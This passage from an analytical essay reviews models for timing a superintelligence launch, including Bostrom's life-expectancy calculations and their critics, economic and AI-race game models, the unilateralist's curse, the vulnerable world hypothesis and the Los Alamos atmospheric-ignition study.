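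His first model allows only two choices, to launch immediately or never to launch. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which works out at 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

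$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The threshold is so high because people could expect to live 35 times as many more years if superintelligence succeeded as they would without it. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life afterwards were also twice as good.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker wait. He writes $m_0$ for mortality before the launch and $m_1$ for mortality after a successful one, and his best risk at launch is

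$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}$$

This is the earlier formula with a small correction, because it now also counts the value of the years people live before the launch. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

| Fall in risk per year | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
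| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years in place of 31.4. A reader who recoded the model found the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

The best delay is longest when safety work makes slow but real progress. When progress is fast, the work is soon finished. When it is very slow, too many people die waiting for each small improvement, and it is better for them to accept the risk while they still can. With no progress at all, launching immediately is best even at a 95 percent risk, but at 99 percent it is best never to launch.

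A launch can be very risky even where the table lists "None". If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice for existing people is to launch today and accept the 50 percent risk. Bostrom's models estimate when waiting longer stops being worthwhile, and for people who will die anyway, that point can come while the risk is still very high.

### Discounting and risk aversion

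Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Because the longer life expectancy is now worth less than twice the shorter one, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between going ahead now and never doing so drops from 97 to 44 percent.

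Delays get longer too. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait rises from nothing to 29 years. If the risk falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the wait becomes 142 years. Delays that were already short hardly change. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, the best wait is still 3.9 years.

Discounting can also shorten the best wait if life after the launch would be far better than life now, because an impatient person wants that life sooner. In Bostrom's example, where life after the launch is twice as good and the discount rate is still 3 percent, it is again best to launch immediately at 50 percent rather than wait 29 years. But an even better life would not justify every gamble. Once that life is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters, and a short wait improves that chance if safety work is quick.

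Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot, so a second batch of years must be worth less to them than the first. To capture this, he uses the function

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $x$ is discounted years of life, adjusted for quality, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra years lose value. Studies in health economics suggest about 0.26. With that value, the person who would have launched immediately at 50 percent waits 4.4 years.

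In this more cautious version, the risk remaining on the best launch date is about 4 percent if safety work halves the risk every year. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the remaining risk is between 18 and 22 percent for any starting risk of 20 percent or more. With slower progress, it can be 60 percent or higher. So moderate risk aversion brings the launch risk down to a level most people would call low only if safety work is fast.

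### Pausing at the last step

The models so far use a constant rate of safety progress. Bostrom thinks progress will speed up once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help with the work. After that, he expects progress to slow as the easier problems run out.

In one of his scenarios, the capable system exists today. Safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more.

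These answers depend heavily on the assumed schedule. Each of the three pauses ends exactly when one of the phases ends, because safety work suddenly slows then. The general finding that a pause is worth most when researchers are learning fastest still holds. Even the 1.3-year pause only cuts a 50 percent risk to 26 percent.

If the decision-maker can also speed up the earlier research, doing so is often best. In a scenario where the capability is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan is to reach the capability immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk starts at 95 percent, however, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another five.

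This is an argument for conditional delay in the narrow sense of holding back adoption but not development. It assumes that a finished system can sit in a laboratory without doing harm. In the model, a pause does harm only because people keep dying and have to wait for better lives. A real system might escape, or somebody might steal it, and reaching that stage sooner would then bring forward the danger as well as the opportunity to learn. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous at this stage. If the death rate doubles, the pause for a starting risk of 80 percent shortens from 6.3 years to 2.6, but the pause for a starting risk of 50 percent stays at 1.3 years.

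### Choosing a policy instead of a date

A decision-maker who does not know the risk can learn about it by testing. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk when the capable system first exists is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work then lowers it on the schedule above. Researchers test the system each time the work has removed another fifth of the risk. The system fails with probability $r$, the risk at that moment, and otherwise passes.

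The first test comes after about two months, when the average estimate of the risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a failure raises the estimate to 64 percent and a pass lowers it to 24 percent, which is still a large risk of catastrophe. Bostrom notes that such tests can identify terrible systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

The best plan is now a rule for what to do after each possible run of results. A system that keeps passing goes ahead early, and one that keeps failing waits. In the scenario where the capability already exists, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose true starting risk was 1 percent and 8.9 years for one that started at 99 percent.

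Testing can either lengthen or shorten the delay. Bostrom compares this plan with the best fixed launch date for a decision-maker who is equally uncertain but has no tests. In the same scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, where safety work in the third phase is twice as fast, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The decision-maker is better off in both cases, because good test results allow an earlier launch than a fixed date would.

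This part of Bostrom's paper is probably the most useful for conditional delay, since a rule about evidence can serve as a release condition. The length of a fixed-term moratorium doesn't depend on what people learn during it. But the model assumes that tests fail at a rate exactly equal to the danger, and tests of real systems may not be nearly as informative. Bostrom adds that testing is worthless unless the people in charge will act on a bad result. He also concedes that allowing deployment only once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

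### Old and young

The best launch date varies widely between people, which a single average hides. In the simplest model, with an initial risk of 50 percent and $k=0.1$, someone with ten years left does best if the launch happens today, while someone with sixty years left does best by waiting twelve and a half years, until the risk is 14 percent. Bostrom points out that poor, sick or unhappy people also have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch.

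On an opposing view, a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. If so, the best delay would be significantly longer, because the young would have much to lose from an early launch and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up no more than a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

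A delay can keep being extended because the young and healthy may prefer to wait longer than the old. If the people who control the launch are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, a new group with the same preference may have replaced them by the time those decades have passed. Bostrom thinks that competition would usually prevent this, but that it could happen under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

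With better medicine, fewer people would die during a pause. Bostrom considers a world in which death rates fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause in the first scenario grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and with a discount rate of 1.5 percent it is about 15 years. Several readers objected that the paper treats this possibility as a side case when it could be an alternative plan. They proposed researching ageing, or preserving bodies and brains for later revival, as ways to save existing people without risking everyone's lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a slower approach to superintelligence, but noted that longevity research has moved slowly and hardly anyone signs up for preservation.

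### Objections to Bostrom's model

One critic attacked the 97 percent threshold by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. The same formula would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the remaining 3 percent could live 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find Bostrom's gamble even worse, because it has a 97 percent chance of leaving nobody to have descendants.

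Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It ignores fairness and the declining value of extra years, so he later built more complicated versions. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that a lottery leaves survivors and victims very unequal, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes.

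The critic answered that the problem remains at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the launch in the timing model comes when the risk has fallen to 32 percent, which corresponds to killing about a third of humanity to benefit the rest. Bostrom's point about inequality is fair, but his distinction between killing and allowing is weaker here, because someone who knowingly launches a machine with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress. The comparison makes it hard to accept average life expectancy as the only standard, though it does not prove that every such gamble is wrong.

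Most of the other criticism concerned the people the model leaves out. On the impersonal view, the lives that a catastrophe would prevent far outweigh the losses from a delay, as Bostrom himself had argued. One reader calculated how long the delay would be if people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for the sake of future generations. For a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table became at least four years, or at least 28 years if people would give up half of their life expectancy.

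The method is crude because it fixes the sacrifice in advance, regardless of what the sacrifice achieves, which is nothing if safety work makes no progress. Still, a preference for launching within months clearly depends on giving future people almost no weight.

Some of that weight may come from existing people's own wishes. Jan Kulveit commented that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end, and that a count of life-years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from a faster launch, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. This answer addresses love for particular people but hardly addresses the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom left to a later analysis. Another commenter doubted that this wish is strong, given how few children people now have and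 how little governments spend on the distant future.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a related objection in *Full speed ahead!*, arguing that an average person would not accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. When everyone's life is at stake, he considers it unacceptably paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really want. He would require informed consent, which Bostrom's paper does not discuss. Because requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, he suggests the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

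The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides for himself, and if the operation fails, his children live on. Bostrom told a critic that analysing the trade-offs can still inform whoever makes the decision, and that the decision will probably not come from an ideally legitimate process. Both points may be true, but neither gives anyone permission to go ahead. A release condition can include consent as a separate requirement, as the Statement on Superintelligence does by demanding strong public support.

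Two further assumptions in the model raise the acceptable risk. The first is that nothing is worse than death. A commenter argued, however, that superintelligence loyal to a few powerful people could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent. The second assumption is that everyone receives the longer life. If only billionaires received it, average life expectancy would barely change, and nearly everyone else would have nothing to gain from the gamble.

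Häggström suspects that the restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown conclusions that his paper encourages. Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one overall. He treats it as one part of a more complex morality and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies, which is a normal way to do philosophy. But in his conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on the person-affecting view, and a hurried policymaker could easily miss the restriction. He does state that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

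### When the benefit is economic growth

In Bostrom's model, the benefit is a longer life. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers a society that uses AI to become richer but faces a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as the AI runs, so the society must decide when to stop.

In Jones's main example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. A year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile at that point, because it adds a tenth of a year's consumption, while the expected loss of life is worth only 0.06 of a year's consumption. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. Once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, they should switch the AI off.

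How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which the parameter $\gamma$ again measures.

| $\gamma$ | Years of running AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

At $\gamma=1$, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, and at $\gamma=2$ only about one in 23. Economists use both values of $\gamma$. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, it is best not to run the AI at all, even at $\gamma=1$, because the gain of 0.1 is already smaller than the loss of 0.12.

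Jones also considers AI that lowers death rates, and finds that this greatly increases the total risk worth taking. Extra wealth is worth less the richer people are, but here they would be risking their lives to live longer. The case for large gambles on superintelligence therefore depends mostly on its medical promise, and is much weaker for someone who expects it to bring riches but no great extension of life.

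Tom Houlden's extension, in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden 2024), lets society pause the AI to make it safer. The post was corrected in August 2025 because the code had found only local optima, and a proper search showed that pausing was worthwhile in some further cases. An optimal date calculated to a tenth of a year can look more reliable than it is.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster growth in general makes an existential catastrophe more likely. In the 2020 version of the argument, as Bostrom summarises it, Aschenbrenner says that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which people can already build technologies that might destroy them but are still too poor to spend much on protecting themselves. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it increased the risk in the near term.

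The first part of the argument is that a society that grows faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a stage carries a 0.1 percent risk each year, passing through it in 50 years instead of 100 cuts the total risk from about 9.5 to 4.9 percent. This reasoning applies to state risks but not to a transition risk, where moving faster may only leave less time to prepare.

Second, richer people will give up more consumption for safety. A simple formula for the yearly hazard shows what this requires:

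$$\delta=\bar{\delta}A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is a constant, $A$ is the level of technology and $x$ is the share of output that people consume instead of spending on safety. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how much technology increases the hazard, and $\beta$ measures how much safety spending reduces it. Suppose technology doubles, and people keep their consumption constant and put all the extra output into safety, so $x$ halves. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, the hazard falls by half. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the hazard rises despite the extra safety spending. People will forgo the extra consumption only if its value to them has fallen enough, which also depends on $\gamma$.

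Safety spending can also change how long a delay needs to be. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk is justified for most of the parameter values he considers, even with no weight on future generations. Suppose that, in the simplest timing model, such spending doubled the rate of safety progress from 0.1 to 0.2. The best wait for humanity would fall from 39 to 23 years, and the risk at launch would halve. The best wait for an average living person would fall from 9 to 7.5 years, so the gap between the two dates would shrink from 30 years to about 15.

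## Rivalry, lone actors and technologies that cannot be avoided

The timing models assume a single decision-maker who chooses when to launch. But several companies and governments may be able to build superintelligence, and a delay lasts only as long as all of them observe it. Conditional delay allows for this, because it can end when further waiting would not reduce the risk, even if the risk is still high. People often call such a risk unavoidable, which can mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence.

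### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

People may mean that somebody else will adopt the technology anyway. To establish this, a developer would have to show that a particular rival is able to go ahead and would do so even if everyone else held back. The developer would also have to show that going first is safer. Let $r_d$ be the risk of catastrophe from the developer's own launch, $r_o$ the risk from the rival's, and $q$ the probability that the rival launches if the developer holds back. If only the first launch matters, and leaving aside other dangers, going first reduces the risk only when

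$$q\,r_o>r_d$$

If the developer's risk is 10 percent and the rival's is 15 percent, $q$ has to exceed two-thirds for going first to reduce the risk. If both are equally careful, going first can't reduce the risk even if the rival is certain to launch. The developer might still want to win for political rather than safety reasons, because of what the rival would do with the power.

Others mean that waiting no longer lowers the risk. To show this, they would need evidence that safety research has stalled and reasons to think that more money or different methods would not restart it. Hardly any evidence of a stall exists yet. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a year of research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, starting from 50 percent, and calls both figures very uncertain. Even proof that research had stalled would not justify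 launching a technology with a 50 percent risk if people were reasonably safe without it.

Finally, going without the technology may be at least as dangerous as adopting it. Showing this requires an estimate of the background hazard and evidence that the technology would remove it. Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, including one in ten from AI, which leaves roughly 7 percent for everything else, or less than 0.1 percent a year. If a year of safety research reduces the technology's risk by one percentage point, humanity is much safer waiting. Waiting would be more dangerous if research slowed to a fiftieth of that rate or some new weapon made the world far more dangerous.

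### Why developers say that somebody else will do it

A developer can avoid having to show that its own product is safe by pointing to a rival. According to Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*, people inside AI laboratories reason that if they don't build human-level AI, somebody less responsible will. The AI company Mechanize goes further in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now, and that bans "will only delay the inevitable". But this concedes that bans can delay a technology, which is all a conditional delay is meant to do.

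A reply published by the Cosmos Institute calls the view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved, and objects that developers can use inevitability as an excuse for speeding up development. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the same story also makes the industry's current path look essential to American prosperity and dominance.

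A developer may be right that its rivals would continue if it stopped, even if it has a motive to say so. But this does not show that the developers could not all stop together. If three laboratories each continue only because the other two would, each is right about its rivals, yet all three could stop at once. Useful evidence would therefore show what rivals would do under a joint halt that everyone could check, and it should come from somebody with no stake in the answer. A developer who sincerely regrets the race should at least support the inspections that would make such a halt possible.

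### The technological completion conjecture

Claims of inevitability often rest on a broader idea, the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) stated in *The Future of Humanity*. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, neglecting a line of research only postpones the result, because better instruments and general understanding eventually reduce the effort needed to a tiny amount. Sandberg's example in *Differential Technology Development* is the programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s, which engineers had mostly built by 1991.

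Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some possible technology is so difficult that even endless effort would not produce it, or if people never develop one that they could have. Sandberg notes that a civilisation with finite time and resources cannot build every possible machine, but he finds this uninteresting because the worry is whether somebody who wants a significant capability could get it.

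A bigger problem is that the conjecture sets no dates. Any technology that is missing today might still arrive in ten thousand years, so the conjecture is hard to refute with historical evidence, and examples such as Babbage's include only inventions that somebody eventually built. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the leading disputes over AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes rather than about the machines. Disputes over this conjecture seem to be mostly philosophical too.

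Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no reason to launch now. Bostrom points out that people can obtain a capability without using it, and conditional delay restricts use. The practical question is whether a restriction can hold for a few decades. Sandberg looks at past bans, none of which was completely effective, and concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when the technology can be developed cheaply and in secret, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved.

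Superintelligence is a mixed case by these criteria. Many parties want it badly, but for now they need enormous data centres to pursue it. Interstellar probes look easier to restrain, at least while launching one takes a large installation and hardly anyone would profit from doing so.

### The unilateralist's curse

A delay can fail even if everyone involved means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. If the step is harmful, most members will probably see that. But the member with the most favourable estimate is the one who goes ahead, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody's estimate is badly wrong. In 1859, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought a few could do little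 harm and released them. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of $N$ actors has an independent probability $p$ of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

With ten actors who are each right 95 percent of the time, there is therefore a 40 percent chance that at least one makes the mistake. With fifty actors, the chance is 92 percent. The formula assumes that errors are independent. AI laboratories read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their errors probably overlap, which would lower the chance. If they all made the same errors, the chance would be 5 percent.

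The paper suggests three remedies. First, actors can pool their evidence, unless it is dangerous to spread. Second, they can correct for their own optimism by asking what the step is worth if everyone else has judged against it. In the paper's example, each of four actors should raise their threshold for proceeding from an estimated value of zero to 1, the size of the typical error. Third, they can keep their opinions but leave the decision to the group, for instance by majority vote. Conditional delay is an example of the third remedy because it replaces separate judgements with a shared rule.

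Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If ten governments must all agree that a technology is safe, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, they have a 40 percent chance of blocking a safe technology. A majority vote guards against both errors. If ten voters each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of one another, the chance that at least six are wrong is about three in a million, though again it would be higher if they tended to make the same mistakes.

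Bostrom and his co-authors consider the objection that much progress came from people who ignored their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that such successes may be easier to remember than the failures, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. Either way, the case for ignoring one's peers is much weaker when a mistake would leave nobody to correct it.

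### How racing reduces safety

Competitors also have selfish reasons to cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, report 2013, journal article 2016) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. When $\mu$ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

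Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$. The enmity $e$ is 0 if teams don't care who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster for nothing. Gain and loss balance at

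$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower $s$. If all capabilities are public, the leader looks only at its lead over the second team, $\Delta$, and chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, again up to 1. A narrow lead therefore produces a dangerous launch. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case $\mu=2$.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
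|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. They rise in every row when the number of teams goes from two to five, and when the enmity doubles. The risk is lowest when teams don't know how close their rivals are, because they have less reason to reduce their precautions.

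However, extra teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At $\mu=5$ and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent.

The teams in this model cannot make agreements, so inspection has no chance to be useful. The model therefore doesn't show that rivals should hide their work from each other. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the danger of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy may make an unrestrained race safer but also harder to end.

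Experimental evidence supports the idea that a close contest is dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The experiment tested whether they responded to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. Governments may behave similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if trailing a rival seemed unacceptable.

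### When rivals would rather wait

Whether racing is rational depends on how large the shared danger is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It models a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone loses. That formula has no term for a catastrophe that destroys both countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes one and still finds that players race however large it is. The catastrophe hits winner and loser alike, so it cancels out when players compare going first with going second.

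The cancellation seems to depend on a rival who will launch regardless. In a hypothetical race between two countries, winning safely is worth 1 to a country, losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, and if neither races, the outcome is worth 0.7 to each. Racing carries a risk $r$ of catastrophe. If the rival races, joining in gives an even chance of winning and is worth $(1-r)/2$, which is better than the 0 from holding back. If the rival holds back, racing is worth $1-r$ and holding back is worth 0.7, so a country should hold back if it thinks the risk is above 30 percent.

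Both countries race below that level, but above it either racing or restraint can persist, depending on whether each country trusts the other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh take a different approach and similarly find that racing can continue indefinitely when risk is low but not when it is high.

Other recent papers also give self-interested reasons for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race increases the danger of nuclear conflict and makes it harder for safety researchers to do useful work, and that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. It argues instead for cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

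These arguments persuade only people who believe the danger is high. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent would still race in the example above, even if its rival put it at 50 percent. Shared evidence about the risk may therefore help sustain a delay as much as the threat of punishment does.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Agreement between governments would not be enough if individuals could build the dangerous technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop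 small groups from acting, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is lower than that for an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

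In Bostrom's main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city and that no punishment would deter them. Secrecy would fail too. A "High-tech Panopticon" might work, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. A state might have to build it in advance, because the warning could come only hours or days before the first attack. When the danger comes from states themselves, his remedy is effective global governance.

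Such a system could destroy humanity's future, because a world government with total surveillance might be impossible to remove. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests safeguards, such as a design that works only with the permission of several independent parties, but he gives no overall verdict. The surveillance system fits the definition of a radical technology, so conditional delay would require assessing it before anyone switched it on.

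In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may produce the people it is meant to stop. His example is from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist who suffered in China's Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but oppression could plausibly create more dangerous people even as surveillance caught a larger share of them.

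Watching everybody is necessary only for technologies that individuals can use in secret. As long as superintelligence requires scarce chips and huge data centres, inspectors can concentrate on those. Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored providers synthesise DNA for everyone else. How intrusive a delay must be therefore depends on how cheap and easy to hide the technology becomes during the delay.

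### Building the defences first

A delay is more useful if people spend it developing protection. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk. This makes sense even if the completion conjecture is true, because people can still influence the order in which inventions arrive. Sandberg observes that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

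He describes three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a power plant. Defensive technologies protect the potential victims of a dangerous technology, and substitutes make that technology unnecessary. Each could serve as a release condition. For example, a delay could end once a particular defence exists and has passed its tests.

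It is hard to know in advance which technologies are protective. DNA synthesisers, for example, help vaccine researchers but could also help someone make a pathogen. Ćirković proposes mapping how possible technologies depend on one another, so that people can identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He admits that critics may think the map too complex to draw, but replies that engineers have often achieved things that experts called impossible. Even a partial map would be useful for a rule that covers only a short list of technologies.

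Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that markets undersupply safety because its benefits go to everyone, including people who pay nothing. He suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax. For some technologies, attack may always be easier than defence. A delay until a defence existed would then never end, and Bostrom concedes that changing the order of invention would only buy time.

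### The stored-computing objection

Some critics argue that pausing AI development would make the eventual launch more dangerous. Manufacturers would keep making more and better chips, and developers could use all of them at once when the pause ended. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* calls this a hardware overhang and lists it among the factors that could increase the risk from AI. If the computing power available for a single AI system doubled every year, then after a five-year pause developers could build a system with 32 times the computing power of the last one. Without the pause, they would have reached that level in five steps and could have studied the system at each step.

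The size of this jump depends on the rules of the pause. If developers are not allowed to build larger systems, they have less reason to buy chips, so the stock of chips would probably grow more slowly. Governments could also limit chip production. Staged adoption, in which developers could double the computing power only once between reviews, would restore the intermediate steps but lengthen the delay.

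The objection is much stronger if the pause collapses. Rivals would have a large stock of chips, no agreed limits and a strong reason to hurry. Cheaper chips would also let more actors build a dangerous system. If their number rose from ten to fifty, the chance in the earlier example that at least one of them wrongly went ahead would rise from 40 to 92 percent. Inspectors could also no longer find them all by looking for giant data centres. A short pause with no plan for resuming could therefore leave the world worse off than no pause. Anyone proposing a pause should settle beforehand how fast developers may scale up afterwards and who will control the chips during the pause.

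## Physical calculation: experiments whose risk was judged low

The risks in the timing models and race models are assumptions, but physicists have tried to calculate whether a few experiments could destroy the world. They did this for the first nuclear explosions and later for two particle colliders, and each time they concluded that it was safe to go ahead. These cases are the closest real examples of meeting a release condition by showing that a risk is low.

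### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

A nuclear explosion makes the air around it so hot that nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough to react, the reaction could in principle spread around the planet. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, studied this problem during the war. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the best-known analysis, report LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first test. It is unclear how closely the report follows the wartime calculations.

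The three physicists compared how fast hot air gains and loses energy. It gains energy when nuclei react and loses energy when fast electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a high estimate.

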